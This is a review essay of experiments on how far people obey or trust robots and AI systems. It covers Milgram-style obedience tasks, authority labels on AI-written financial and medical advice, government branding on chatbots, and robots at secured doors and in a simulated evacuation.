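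An experiment with electric shocks does not fit this explanation well. *Obedience to robot* (Grzyb, Maj and Doliński, 2023) used the shortened version of Milgram's procedure. Twenty people took orders from a professor and 20 from a humanoid robot, and 90% of the robot group obeyed fully. The researchers detected no difference between the groups, even though the participants apparently believed they were hurting someone.

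But 20 people per group is too few to rule out a substantial difference. Even if exactly 90% had obeyed in both groups, the 95% interval for the gap would be roughly

±1.96 × √(2 × 0.9 × 0.1 / 20) ≈ ±19 points.

A true human advantage of 15 points could easily have gone unnoticed. Obedience in this version of the procedure is also so high that a human could not get much more of it than a robot. Participants may also have assumed that a university would not let a robot injure anyone, as one of Milgram's participants assumed about his experimenter. An employee whose AI supervisor asks for something unethical may not have that reassurance.

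### Tedious work under a robot

People have obeyed robots less than humans even when the task harmed nobody, so harm to others also can't be the whole explanation. Most of this evidence is older and involves machines much less capable than current AI systems.

Cormier, Newman and colleagues (2013), in *Would You Do as a Robot Commands?*, asked people at the University of Manitoba to rename computer files by hand, changing the ending from .jpg to .png. The researchers said they needed the data for machine learning, and told participants three times that they could leave whenever they thought they had done enough. The experimenter was a 27-year-old actor in a lab coat for half the participants and a Nao, a 58-centimetre humanoid robot with a childlike voice, for the rest. Anyone who tried to stop heard a series of prods modelled on Milgram's. The session ended after 80 minutes, or earlier if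 the participant kept insisting on leaving.

Two of the researchers report in the World Economic Forum's *Can robots be managers, too?* (2014) that 86% of participants continued for the full 80 minutes under the human, compared with 46% under the robot. People argued with the robot and proposed compromises, and many then went back to work. Some said afterwards that they had carried on even though they thought the robot might be broken.

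The 40-point gap does not support the conclusion in IEEE Spectrum's *Study Suggests That You Will Obey Your Future Robot Boss* that people will probably obey robots "nearly as predictably" as humans. A hidden operator in the next room also controlled the robot and sometimes improvised its replies, so the 46% figure does not measure how people respond to an autonomous machine's conversation. Even so, nearly half the participants kept doing a dull job for a small robot after they had said they wanted to stop.

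*Comparing obedience and efficiency in tedious task performance* (Maj, Grzyb and colleagues, 2025) repeated and extended this kind of experiment and found a smaller gap, with 63% of participants obeying a humanoid robot and 75% obeying a human. People may have become more used to taking instructions from machines since 2013, or the change may be due to chance or differences in procedure. An experiment would need about 230 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 12 points, and robot experiments are usually much smaller.

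Maj and colleagues also found that people worked more slowly and less effectively for the robot. Counting who stays to the end can therefore overstate how well people comply.

The 2021 paper *Robot Authority in Human-Robot Teaming* measured compliance by how long people kept working. Participants searched radar images for hostile vehicles while a coach gave them feedback, and they could ask to move on to a test whenever they felt ready. The first four times they asked, the coach urged them, more firmly each time, to keep practising. The scores on the screen were fake and always slightly above the pass mark, so participants had reason to think they had practised enough. The coach was a woman, a Nao robot, or a Roomba vacuum cleaner with a new shell and a camera. All three used scripted lines, and the two robots had the same synthetic voice.

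| Coach | Average further practice after first asking to stop | Further images examined |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 1,292 seconds (21.5 minutes) | 86 |
| Nao | 574 seconds (9.6 minutes) | 28 |
| Modified Roomba | 588 seconds (9.8 minutes) | 32 |

These averages come from 60 people, 20 for each coach, and chance alone is unlikely to produce so large a gap between the human and the robots. The averages may understate how long people will comply, because the researchers excluded seven participants who had not finished within an hour, some of whom may have been the most obedient in the study. Unlike Maj and colleagues, the researchers found no reliable difference between coaches in how accurately people worked.

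They then repeated the experiment with 91 cadets at the US Air Force Academy, who had trained in a strict chain of command, and added a robot about six feet tall. Despite this training, the cadets also complied less with the robot coaches than with the human one. Making the robots larger or more human in appearance had at most a weak effect.

### Role and perceived mind

A job title may give a human more authority than it gives a machine, even if people treat the two alike when neither has a title. In the coins task, the other Prolific user was a stranger with no more right to make rules than ChatGPT. Supervisors, experimenters and coaches, by contrast, have jobs that involve telling people what to do. In most of the experiments where a human held one of these roles, people obeyed the human more than a machine in the same role. The shock experiment is an exception, but a weak one because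 it was small.

Supervisors in real workplaces can also reward and punish people. *From Tool to Agent* (2026) describes managerial AI that made compliance the default and put employees who deviated at a disadvantage. Those conditions could make employees obey the AI whether or not they thought it had the right to give orders.

Saunderson and Nejat (2021), in *Persuasive robots should avoid authority*, distinguished formal authority, which comes from a role, from real authority, which they tested by letting a robot control monetary rewards and penalties. U of T Engineering News' *humanoid robots that behave with less authority are more persuasive* gives a boss, a teacher and a parent as examples of people with formal authority. In one version, the robot was the experimenter and the participant dealt with nobody else. In the other, the lead researcher was the experimenter and the robot was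 a peer that helped with the tasks. Each participant did three tasks twice, once with the robot offering money for correct answers and once with it imposing penalties for wrong ones.

The robot was generally less persuasive as an authority figure than as a peer. OpenGov Asia suggests that people may not see a robot as a legitimate authority because social robots are still uncommon. In Popular Science's *Do we trust robots enough to put them in charge?*, Saunderson said that men in the study may have felt threatened by a robot in charge, though he called this speculative.

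The result suggests that a grander title does not always make a machine more influential. But the two versions differed in more than the robot's title. When the robot was a peer, a human researcher was visibly in charge, and participants may have taken the robot's help more seriously because he had introduced it. The experiment also measured persuasion rather than obedience, and a robot that is bad at persuading people might still get them to obey an order.

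Lanz and colleagues favour an explanation based on perceived mind, which is how far people see something as able to think, intend and feel. In their first experiment, perceived mind helped explain why employees followed the AI supervisor less. They then varied perceived mind between two AI supervisors in the second experiment and between two human supervisors in the third. An employee might expect a human boss to be hurt by a refusal, or to accept some of the blame for an unethical act. Someone who sees little mind in an AI supervisor has less reason to expect either. People following a written rule about coins have no continuing relationship with whoever chose it, so the rule-setter's mind may hardly matter to them.

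The robot studies provide only limited support for this explanation. *Please continue, we need more data* (Geiskkovitch, Seo and colleagues, 2016) followed up the file-renaming study with experiments that included a human, a remote-controlled robot and robots with different bodies. About half of the participants kept working for a robot after saying they wanted to stop. The researchers found no effect of the robot's body or of whether it seemed autonomous, and suggested that its perceived authority mattered more. If people obeyed robots less only because they saw no mind behind the orders, they should have obeyed the remote-controlled robot more. The coach study also found no difference between the Nao and the Roomba, although the Nao looks far more human. The paper notes, however, that the two robots spoke and behaved identically, so participants may have seen similar minds in them.

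A modified coins task could help separate these explanations. In some groups, following the rule would take money from another participant. Researchers would tell participants that the rule came from a stranger, a human supervisor or an AI supervisor. If only harm mattered, compliance with the human and the AI should differ whenever another person lost money, even if the human was a stranger. If only role mattered, compliance with the two supervisors should differ even when nobody else was affected. Researchers could then test perceived mind by varying how the AI supervisor talked about its own reasons and feelings.

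### The university behind the machine

A participant who kept renaming files for the Nao might have been obeying the robot, the researchers who had put it in charge, or the University of Manitoba. Chang, Rea and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Authoritative Presence in Social Robots*, raise this problem with earlier studies, including the file-renaming and coach experiments. In those studies, the robot's authority came from the human researchers, who had to introduce it as an experimenter or a coach.

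Cormier and colleagues saw signs of this in their own results. In a passage that IEEE Spectrum quotes, they write that participants may shift the role of authority from the robot to a person. Their cover story made this more likely, because they told participants that the study was helping the engineering department test a new robot with advanced artificial intelligence. Someone who stayed for 80 minutes may have done so as a favour to the engineers.

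Cormier and colleagues tested only a human actor and a robot, so their results cannot show how much of the 46% obedience rate with the robot was due to the robot rather than the university. Suppose 35% of people would have renamed files for 80 minutes if a printed notice from the university had told them to continue whenever they tried to stop. The robot would then have added 11 percentage points, and the actor, whom 86% obeyed, would have added 51. If 46% would have obeyed the notice, the robot would have added nothing. The gap between the actor and the robot is 40 points in both cases.

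Part of the 40-point gap may reflect a difference in institutional backing. The same university backed both experimenters, but participants could easily have seen the actor in the lab coat as a member of staff and the robot as a product on trial, which would have given the actor more of the university's authority.

Some evidence suggests that participants were not simply doing what they thought the university wanted. The researchers had told them three times that they could leave whenever they liked, but the robot prodded them to stay. Those who stayed gave more weight to the robot's latest instruction than to the researchers' earlier assurance. This evidence is ambiguous, though, because they may have taken the prods as a sign of what the researchers really wanted.

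The coach study has the same problem in a milder form. The experimenter introduced the robot coach and left the room, then secretly watched through a webcam. Participants seemed not to know that anyone was watching, and some talked back to the robot in strong language, so they probably did not comply out of fear of a human observer. But the experimenter had given the coach its job, and the paper describes the coach as having a degree of delegated authority.

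Chang and colleagues tried to design a robot that would gain authority from its own behaviour. They first interviewed 11 researchers who had secretly operated robots in experiments about how they kept participants from suspecting a human operator. The researchers typically kept conversations simple, replied after a short and steady delay, moved the robot consistently, and avoided having it react to things it seemed unable to see. Chang and colleagues reversed these practices, so their robot chatted freely, replied after irregular delays, changed speed as it moved, and commented on people's actions with its back turned. They hoped it would seem unusually capable or operated by a person.

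In an online experiment, 942 people in Taiwan watched videos of either this robot or a more conventional one guiding a visitor around a history museum. They imagined being the visitor and said whether they would agree to four requests, such as walking the robot to its charger or donating 1,000 yen to robot research. People agreed to an average of 3.53 requests from the unusual robot and 3.42 from the conventional one. The difference was barely statistically significant (p = 0.047), and participants who agreed didn't have to do anything beyond watching a 30-second video. Participants also reported feeling less authority in the room with the unusual robot, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted.

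The museum may help explain this odd combination. Most participants said they could decide for themselves regardless of the robot's authority, but a few said it had authority because it represented the museum. Chang and colleagues think people may have had the museum in mind when they answered the question about authority in the room. Participants who reported more authority agreed to more requests, which is consistent with the museum affecting compliance. But both robots represented the same museum, so the experiment cannot show how much the museum's name contributed.

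An institution's influence makes it hard for robot designers to measure the robot's own effect, but that influence is what matters to a ministry that puts its crest on a chatbot.

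## Experiments that change only the label on the advice

Researchers have tested source labels by putting different names on the same medical or financial advice. Related experiments add or remove a government's symbols. The labels usually shift people's ratings a little. Few of the experiments record whether anyone acts on the advice, and several that appear to test an official label actually changed something else.

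### A ministry's logo on good and bad plans

Alon-Barkat ran his survey on the Israeli environment ministry's symbols in early 2018. Each of the 859 participants read two short plans, one for cutting air pollution around Haifa Bay, an industrial area in northern Israel, and one for increasing recycling. One plan was strong and the other weak. For example, the strong version of the air-pollution plan would increase supervision of polluting factories, while the weak version would reduce it and tell the public more about the ministry's efforts.

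About a third of participants saw the plans with the ministry's logo, its usual green colour and a picture of a comedian from one of its advertising campaigns. Another third saw an invented logo, blue instead of green, and pictures of strangers. The rest saw plain black and white pages. Everyone then answered six questions about their trust in each plan, on a scale from 1 to 7. The regression results imply these averages:

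| Symbols on the page | Trust in the strong plan | Trust in the weak plan | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.41 | 3.65 | 0.76 |
| Invented | 4.55 | 3.95 | 0.61 |
| The ministry's own | 4.58 | 4.20 | 0.38 |

The ministry's symbols raised trust in the weak plan by 0.55 points compared with a plain page. They raised trust in the strong plan by only 0.17 points, which could be due to chance. This halved the gap in trust between the two plans, although people still trusted the weak plan with the symbols less than the strong plan without them.

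Much of the gain seems to have come from showing any symbols at all. Invented symbols raised trust in the weak plan by about 0.30 points, and the ministry's own symbols added another 0.25 (95% interval 0.02 to 0.48). Across both plans, real symbols raised trust by 0.14 points more than invented ones, which is about a tenth of a standard deviation and could be due to chance. The real symbols were also shown together, so the comedians may have mattered more than the logo.

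The survey told all participants, including those who saw the invented logo, that the plans came from the ministry's annual work plan. Alon-Barkat therefore changed the authority cues but not the source label. His result shows the effect of symbols when people already know which ministry a message comes from. A crest might have a larger effect when it appears on a chatbot whose owner people could not otherwise identify.

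People who saw the ministry's symbols spent about 20% less time on the plans than people who saw plain pages. In a memory test, 57% of them scored zero, compared with 44% of the plain-page group. Both results fit Alon-Barkat's theory that familiar symbols discourage close reading. But he estimated that shorter reading time explained only about 19% of the symbols' effect on trust in the weak plans, so most of the effect must have another cause.

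### People with a stake in the plan

In the Missouri exam experiment, the source mattered mostly to students whom the exam would not affect. By the same logic, people who live around Haifa Bay should pay less attention to a logo on a plan to clean the air there. *The emotive effect of government branding on citizens' trust and its boundaries* (Alon-Barkat, 2019) tested this prediction with the same survey. Of the participants, 496 came from the Haifa Bay area, where news reports linking the pollution to cancer had alarmed residents a few years earlier. The other 363 came from similar cities in the centre of the country. The Haifa Bay group rated the plan as far more relevant to them than the other group did.

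The prediction failed. Compared with plain pages, the ministry's symbols raised trust in the air-pollution plan by 0.63 points in the Haifa Bay group and by 0.16 in the other group. The difference between the groups was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.061), so the safest conclusion is that having a stake did not protect people from the symbols. It probably did not make them more susceptible either, because the recycling plan produced a similar pattern even though both groups found it about equally relevant.

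Distrust may explain the pattern better. About half of the Haifa Bay group (51%) scored the air-pollution plan below the middle of the trust scale, compared with 34% of the other group, so symbols had more room to raise their scores. Across both groups, 21% of people who saw plain pages gave the plan a score of 2 or less, compared with 11% of those who saw the ministry's symbols. Symbols may be better at reducing strong distrust than at strengthening moderate trust.

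Alternatively, the residents may have cared about the plan but been unable to evaluate it, like the man with the housing form. Alon-Barkat chose air pollution partly because it is scientifically complicated, so living near it does not make people better judges of policy. But people don't need chemistry to see that supervising polluting factories less is a poor way to reduce pollution, and the Haifa Bay group was still no better than the other at telling the strong plan from the weak one. Perhaps people on an online survey panel skim whatever they read. If so, they might read a real notice about their own street more carefully.

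Other government logos have had different effects. Alon-Barkat cites an experiment by Karens and colleagues (2016) in which the European Commission's logo raised students' trust in its policies by about 0.7 standard deviations, nearly three times the effect of the Israeli symbols. In *Altering Credibility Through Short-term Government Branding*, Behar-Villegas and Koç (2022) found that a logo that belongs to a particular administration and disappears with it can make government institutions less credible. A crest that people associate with the state may therefore help a chatbot, but one they associate with the current president may harm it.

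### A financial planner's title on AI advice

In *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice*, Kapadia, Chandrasekharan and Saha (2026) changed the source label. They wrote eight stories about people facing financial decisions, such as whether to pay off a credit card. ChatGPT produced a neutral, analytical answer to each. The researchers rewrote each answer by hand in the measured style of a certified financial planner and in the chatty style of an online forum, keeping the facts, numbers and recommendation the same.

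Each of 285 US adults rated four pieces of advice by answering ten questions, including how well the advice fitted the situation, how good it was overall and whether they would rely on it. Of these adults, 100 saw correct labels, 92 saw no labels and 93 saw false labels. Some of those who saw false labels read ChatGPT's answer labelled as a certified financial planner's.

With the planner's label, the AI advice scored higher than it did with no label, both for fit and for overall quality. The difference was d = 0.47 on each, meaning that the averages were 0.47 standard deviations apart. This would be a fairly large effect for two or three words above a paragraph, but the estimate is imprecise. Only about half of the falsely labelled group saw this combination. Assuming 46 people with the planner's label and 92 with no label, the 95% interval is roughly

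0.47 ± 1.96 × √(1/46 + 1/92 + 0.47² / (2 × 138)) ≈ 0.47 ± 0.36,

or from 0.11 to 0.83. The researchers also highlighted these two differences because they were the clearest of many, and the largest results in a long list tend to be overestimates. They describe the analysis as exploratory and warn against treating it as proof of cause and effect.

The main statistical model pooled the two false labels on the AI advice, the planner's and the forum's. Compared with no label, a false label raised the advice's scores for fit and overall quality by d = 0.42 each, but there was no detectable gain in trust or willingness to rely on the advice. Correct labels also raised the fit score, by d = 0.40. Since the correct label told readers that the advice came from an AI, the planner's prestige cannot fully explain the higher fit scores. Perhaps any label helps, or perhaps the people who saw no labels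 were harsher judges by chance.

*Trustworthy FinAlnce* (2026), by the same three researchers, analyses what appears to be the same experiment, so it is not independent confirmation. It groups the questions into separate judgments about the message, its safety and the knowledge of its source. These are the effects of the planner's label (compared with no label) and the planner's writing style (compared with the AI's), in standard deviations:

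| Judgment | Planner's label | Planner's style |
|---|---|---|
| The source is knowledgeable | +0.23 | +0.14 |
| The message is clear, well reasoned and fits the situation | +0.19 | +0.33 |
| The advice could mislead or cause financial harm | −0.17 (could be chance) | −0.25 |

The label mainly affected what people thought of the source, and the style mainly affected what they thought of the message and its safety, though each had some effect on both kinds of judgment. The two effects mostly added together, so a deployer that gave its chatbot both a professional title and a professional manner could expect to gain from each. The first paper suggested that labels had an especially strong effect on how people judged AI-written advice, but the second paper's more formal test gives little support for this.

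Style had an effect even without a label. Among people who saw no labels, the planner-style advice beat the AI-style advice on eight of the ten questions. Removing a misleading title from a chatbot may therefore leave some of its apparent authority, because it can still write like a professional.

### Doctors, nurses and health departments

Several experiments compare how people judge health advice labeled as coming from a human or an AI. In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, about 1,050 people rated medical advice that supposedly came from a human, an AI, or a human working with an AI. They rated the human's advice as more reliable than the AI's (d = 0.28) and more empathetic (d = 0.27), but no easier to understand. An effect of 0.28 means that a randomly chosen rating of the human-labeled advice would be higher than a randomly chosen rating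 of the AI-labeled advice about 58% of the time, compared with 50% if the label had no effect.

Advice from a human working with an AI scored no better than advice from an AI alone. If patients react to real services the same way, a hospital may gain little by saying that its staff helped write its chatbot's answers. Naming a hospital can even backfire. Degachi, Niforatos and Kortuem (2026), in *The effect of agent persona on source-clicking, reliance and trust*, cite research by Lupetti and colleagues (2023) in which users were less likely to call an agent competent when it referred to professionals at a local hospital. They suggest that the references made the agent look like the professionals' subordinate.

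*Understanding Trust Toward Human versus AI-generated Health Information* (2025) tests the label on health information separately from its true author. Information labeled as coming from a human professional had an average trust score of 3.80, compared with 3.67 for information labeled as coming from AI, a gap of about a fifth of a standard deviation. Readers gave the highest score, 3.92, to text that a language model had written under a human label, and the lowest, 3.56, to human-written text under an AI label. In these averages, the actual source made a larger difference than the label. Text from the language model scored about 0.23 points higher than text from humans, while the human label added 0.13. The researchers nevertheless suggest that the label may matter more than the source.

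These experiments mostly measure what people think of the advice. *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice* comes closer to measuring action by also testing whether people thought a character in a story should follow the advice, which was attributed to a human nurse, an AI nurse or ChatGPT. After allowing for other factors, the stated source accounted for about 3% of the variation in how credible people found the advice, but about 1% of the variation in whether they thought the character should follow it.

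Physicians' diagnoses are better evidence because they are decisions. *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* reports an experiment in which physicians received X-rays with diagnostic advice labeled as coming from either an AI or a human radiologist. Some X-rays had markings that showed what the advice referred to. Physicians were most accurate with marked X-rays and advice labeled as AI, and they rated advice with the AI label more highly than advice with the radiologist label. The professional title therefore gave the advice no advantage. But all the advice was correct, so the experiment could detect whether physicians rejected good advice, but not whether they followed bad advice. Physicians can also read X-rays themselves, which most patients cannot do.

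*Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (2025) tested several versions of a chatbot, including a friendly one and a "Health-Dept-Bot" that drew on a government body's authority. ASHAs, who are community health workers in India, decided whether to accept the chatbot's answers, some of which were wrong. On fairly clear-cut questions, such as when a child should have a vaccination, they accepted more than half of the wrong answers.

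The health department's chatbot made the workers more discerning. Based on the workers' accounts, the researchers concluded that its interface slowed them down, while the friendly version's manner felt like a colleague agreeing with them and led them to accept answers without thinking. In Israel, by contrast, people read faster when they saw the ministry's symbols. One possible reason is that a health department matters to a health worker's job, whereas the Israeli survey participants had nothing to lose by skimming a plan. The chatbot versions also differed in tone, so the department's name may not be what slowed the workers down.

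### Writing style as an authority cue

Degachi and her co-authors tested tone without a label. They wrote two versions of a chatbot conversation about coffee and heart health, one scientific (with statistics and technical terms) and one friendly (with jokes and emojis). In a preliminary check, two-thirds of readers thought the scientific version sounded like a health expert, and a quarter thought the friendly one did. Both versions contained one false statement and linked to pages with the correct information.

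In the main experiment, 57 people read one of the versions and then answered three true-or-false questions, with a tiny bonus for each correct answer. The two groups did not differ detectably in accuracy, agreement with the chatbot or trust. But with fewer than 30 people per group, the experiment would probably have missed any difference smaller than about half a standard deviation, so it cannot rule out effects as large as those in the label experiments.

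Degachi and colleagues found that people opened the source pages more often after reading the friendly version, but this result is fragile. Two-thirds of participants never clicked a link, while four opened source pages more than 20 times each. The researchers used a Poisson model, which assumes that a count's variance is about equal to its mean once the model accounts for other influences. The overall variance was about 16 times the mean, so the p-values may make the result look more certain than it is.

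The links may have acted as authority cues too. One participant was satisfied because the chatbot had provided links, but admitted not checking them. A government chatbot that cites official pages could gain trust in the same way, whether or not the pages support its answers.

### Chatbots on government pages

In three large survey experiments on government chatbots, every participant dealt with a government service, and the researchers varied something about it other than the official label.

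| Country | Participants | What the researchers changed |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 5,019 | Whether the page had a chatbot, and how the chatbot looked and introduced itself |
| Estonia | 1,058 | How much information the chatbot asked for, and whether it explained its answer |
| China | 318 | Whether a human or a chatbot gave the service, and whether people first read good or bad news about the government |

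The Behavioural Insights Team (BIT), a British consultancy that began as a government unit, ran the UK trial in November 2023. Participants used government web pages to answer questions about a rent increase and a child's constipation, according to BIT's *AI chatbots in public services* (2023). One group had only the pages, and four groups also had a chatbot running on an OpenAI model.

People with access to a chatbot had a more positive view of AI, although only 40% of them sent it a message. About 75% thought the government should use AI to help with such problems, compared with 63% of people without a chatbot. Trust in AI in general was also higher with a chatbot, but BIT's published figures are inconsistent. Its slides give 46% without a chatbot and 53% to 59% with one, while its article gives 56% and 63%. However, people with a chatbot answered slightly fewer questions correctly than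 those without. BIT checked the conversations and found no wrong information, so it suspects that the chatbot distracted people from a page that was already simple.

BIT suggests that the government website may have made the chatbot seem more credible. The trial cannot confirm this, because every chatbot was on a government page. Testing it would have required a comparison group that used the same chatbot and text on a page without government branding.

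In *When citizens meet the chatbot*, Alishani and Homburg (2025) asked people in Estonia to read about a character who used a government "virtual assistant" to renew a passport or get medical help. Neither feature they varied had a detectable effect on whether people would use such a service. They also measured trust in government, which barely predicted people's intentions. In their model for the passport service, someone with the highest possible trust in government would score only about 0.2 points higher on the seven-point intention scale than someone with the lowest (6 × 0.034).

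The model adjusted for people's trust in the technology and how useful they found the chatbot, so this result suggests that trust in government adds little beyond those two attitudes. Trust in government could still influence the attitudes themselves. If it works by making people trust the technology, the adjustment would have removed that part of its effect. The result therefore doesn't rule out the idea that trust in an institution transfers to its chatbot, even though it seems to contradict it.

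In the Chinese experiment in *Trusting Humans or Bots?*, people saw more risk in the chatbot than in the human agent and were less willing to use it, although they did not trust the service itself detectably less. The experiment also found a link between trust in government and trust in the service, but the analysis related people's answers about one to their answers about the other, and someone who tends to give generous ratings would score highly on both. The researchers randomly assigned good or bad news, which can change what people think of a government, but this is different from adding or removing a label that tells them the government is involved.

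### From ratings to actions

People's ratings do not always match their actions. In the coins experiment, people felt closer to another Prolific user than to ChatGPT, but they followed both rules equally often. In the UK trial, chatbots raised support for government AI but slightly lowered the number of correct answers. People's attitudes also depended on how BIT phrased the question. They were more willing to trust an app for emergency alerts, such as flood warnings, than any other use of AI that BIT listed, yet 62% said that AI should not be used in emergency services.

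The effect of a small change in ratings depends on how close people already are to acting. Suppose people follow advice whenever their trust in it passes a personal threshold, and that a label raises everyone's trust by 0.25 standard deviations, about the overall effect of the Israeli symbols. If trust and thresholds together follow a normal distribution, the share who follow the advice would change like this:

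| Would follow without the label | Would follow with the label |
|---|---|
| 5% | 8% |
| 50% | 60% |
| 95% | 97% |

The label would therefore matter most when people are undecided about the advice. An experiment would need about 400 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the change from 50% to 60%, and about 1,350 in each group for the change from 95% to 97%. A small experiment with an easy request could find no effect even if the same label would affect many people facing a harder choice. The calculation also assumes that all the extra trust carries over into the decision. The financial-advice experiment gives some reason to doubt this, because false labels raised ratings of the AI advice's quality without detectably increasing people's willingness to rely on it.

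Real consequences could change the results in either direction. People deciding about their own savings might read the advice more carefully than people rating a stranger's options, and so pay less attention to a title. If they could not judge the advice, they might rely on the title more. The Haifa Bay results suggest that personal concern alone does not make people ignore symbols, but nobody in that survey had to make a decision.

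Medical researchers have already used a design that could test how an institution's name affects real decisions. In *Do as AI say*, practising physicians in the United States and Canada diagnosed eight cases using advice labelled as coming from either an AI model or an experienced radiologist, Dr. S. Johnson. A version for the public could give everyone the same chatbot's answers about benefit deadlines, some of them wrong, and pay people for each deadline they got right. The page would carry a ministry's name, an unknown company's name or no name, and participants could take a little extra time to check the official rules. If the ministry's name made people accept more right and wrong answers alike, it would be raising their trust but not improving their judgment. If it mainly made them accept more wrong answers, as the Israeli results on weak plans might suggest, the ministry would have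 a reason to leave its name off until the chatbot was more accurate.

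## Field experiments with robots that carry a sign or a role

In most of the label experiments, people rated advice or imagined following it. Other researchers have put robots at locked doors, in a smoky hallway and beside a queue, and recorded what people did. The robots carried a company's name, an emergency sign or a guard's uniform, and people usually complied. But few of these experiments compared the same robot with and without its marking, so it is usually unclear how much the marking contributed.

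### A delivery robot at the dormitory door

In March 2016 Serena Booth, a Harvard student, placed a knee-high wheeled robot at two student dormitories whose doors open only with a card, and the robot asked passers-by to let it in (Booth, Tompkin and colleagues, 2017, *Piggybacking Robots*). Signs at the doors told residents not to let anyone follow them inside, and less than a week earlier the students had received an email about thieves who got in that way.

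In some trials the robot was plain. In others it posed as a delivery robot from Robot Grub, a company the researchers had invented and given a website. It carried a box of cookies in a clear case etched with the company's web address and added, "I am making a delivery."

| Robot and request | Individuals who helped | Groups that helped |
|---|---|---|
| Plain robot asking to enter | 3 of 16 (19%) | 10 of 14 (71%) |
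| Delivery robot asking to enter | 16 of 21 (76%) | 8 of 10 (80%) |
| Plain robot asking to leave | 4 of 10 (40%) | 1 of 1 |

The disguise raised the rate of help from people on their own by 57 percentage points. The samples were small, so the 95% interval runs from about 31 to 84 points, but even the low end is a large effect. The disguise made little difference to groups, most of which let the robot in without it.

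The company's name probably explains little of this, because nobody could have known or trusted a company that did not exist. The disguise also added cookies and a spoken reason for the visit. Almost everyone who met the disguised robot thought it was delivering cookies, while many who met the plain one said they could not tell what it was there to do. Booth and her co-authors think the plain robot seemed less legitimate because it had no apparent purpose. The disguise gave the robot a reason to be at the door, but not a right to give orders. The cookies also came from a real shop that students knew, so they may have trusted the robot partly because they trusted the shop. Testing a robot with the same cookies and the same sentence but no company name would have helped to separate these explanations.

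A small Belgian experiment found a similar pattern. In *Security Risks of Social Robots Used to Persuade and Manipulate*, Wolfert, Deschuyteneer and colleagues (2020) placed Pepper, a humanoid robot, at a secured door in Ghent, where staff had strict instructions to let nobody in. Of 20 people who met the plain robot, 40% let it through, 20% challenged it and refused, and the rest ignored it. When it came back at lunchtime as a pizza delivery robot, staff let it in in all of about a dozen encounters. The researchers point out that the pizza gave the robot a clear role and occupied its hands, so it needed help with the door. They did not assign people to the two versions at random, and lunchtime may have made the pizza especially welcome.

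People at Harvard often helped the robot despite being suspicious of it. In 15 of the 72 trials somebody mentioned that the robot might be a bomb, and people had helped it in 13 of those 15. People helped in 51% of the other trials. The gap could be due to chance (p = 0.078), so it doesn't show that fear of a bomb makes people more helpful. Some participants may have thought of a bomb only when an interviewer asked afterwards about their concerns. Booth and colleagues suggest that people who did suspect a bomb may have assumed that somebody else, such as the dormitory's security guard, would deal with it.

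Harvard SEAS's *In automaton we trust* reports that only one of the 108 participants asked the robot whether it had card access. The robot ignored the question and repeated its request to enter, and the participant's group let it in. People also let other people in. Booth and colleagues cite a US aviation report in which undercover agents followed airport employees into restricted areas in 71 of 75 attempts. The Harvard experiment did not test a human visitor for comparison, so it does not show that people trust robots more than human strangers.

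### An emergency guide robot in a smoky hallway

Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016) describes an experiment with 42 volunteers, most of them students. A brightly coloured robot with the words "Emergency Guide Robot" on its side led each volunteer to a conference room to fill in a survey and read an article. A hidden researcher controlled the robot. For some volunteers, the robot first went into the wrong room and circled it twice.

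The researchers then filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. When the volunteers opened the door, they saw the robot lit up in the smoke. It pointed them to an exit at the back of the building, away from the doorway they had come in through, which was marked with exit signs.

Booth and colleagues report that all 26 people in the main experiment followed the robot. *The Development of Overtrust*, a psychological study of why people rely too much on machines, reports that the robot had performed badly in half of the earlier demonstrations. If 13 people had just seen it get lost on the way to a meeting room, then all 13 still followed it. That result is compatible with a true rate of following as low as 75%, which is still high after such a failure.

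Several participants said afterwards that the sign, which lit up during the evacuation, had made the robot seem more legitimate. This is the only direct evidence that the label mattered, and people are often poor judges of what influenced them, as Milgram's interviews suggest. Participants over-complied with the labelled robot, but because all of them saw the sign, the experiment cannot show how much of their compliance was due to it. An unmarked robot with the same lights and pointing arms might also have persuaded all 26.

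Comparing robots with and without the sign would take many more people. If 60% of people would follow an unmarked robot and 75% a marked one, each group would need about 150 people for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The situation would also have to be less persuasive than this one, because a sign cannot raise a compliance rate that is already 100%.

The researchers tried some variants on the remaining 16 volunteers. In one, the robot stopped moving on the way to the conference room, and an experimenter said that it had broken down. Georgia Tech Research Institute reports that people still followed it in the emergency. This counts against the idea that they obeyed only because the researchers had vouched for the robot, though the volunteers may have assumed that somebody had repaired it.

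People questioned the robot's directions only in another variant, where it made obvious mistakes during the emergency itself. Even then, some obeyed when it sent them towards a dark room blocked by furniture. This is the clearest over-compliance in the study, because in the main experiment the robot at least pointed to a real exit. People may have cared more about mistakes made during the emergency because they saw finding a meeting room and escaping a fire as separate jobs, and the sign presented the robot as competent only at the second. This is only a guess, because each variant had so few people.

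The researchers suggest that the robot became an "authority figure" under time pressure. *The Development of Overtrust* notes that people did not follow a faulty robot in the researchers' earlier virtual experiments, where nobody was in danger. It proposes that danger makes people more willing to hand responsibility to the machine, which resembles Milgram's agentic state. But danger may not fully explain the behavior, because the volunteers could have trusted the researchers to keep them safe, as one of Milgram's participants did.

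The 100% rate should not be taken as typical of evacuation robots. *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research* (Wagner, 2021) cites another team's simulated evacuation in which a physical robot persuaded only about 12% of people to follow it. Wagner, who helped run the Georgia Tech study, knew of no other physical tests with human participants outside his own group's work.

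### A title compared with a claim to know the way

One simulation did vary what the robot called itself. Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues, in *Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation*, recruited people online to move through a virtual office. A robot led them to a meeting room by an obviously roundabout route. An emergency then began, and a crowd ran to the left while the robot offered to lead the participant to the right. About 60 people saw each message:

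| Robot's message | Share who followed it |
|---|---|
| None | 12% |
| An invitation to follow it | 22% |
| An invitation, "because I am a robot" | 25% |
| An invitation, "because I am an emergency robot" | 32% |
| An invitation, "because I know the closest exit" | 44% |

The rate was about 7 points higher with the word "emergency" added (95% interval roughly −9 to 23), so the title may have had no effect or quite a large one. An experiment would need about 700 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 7 points.

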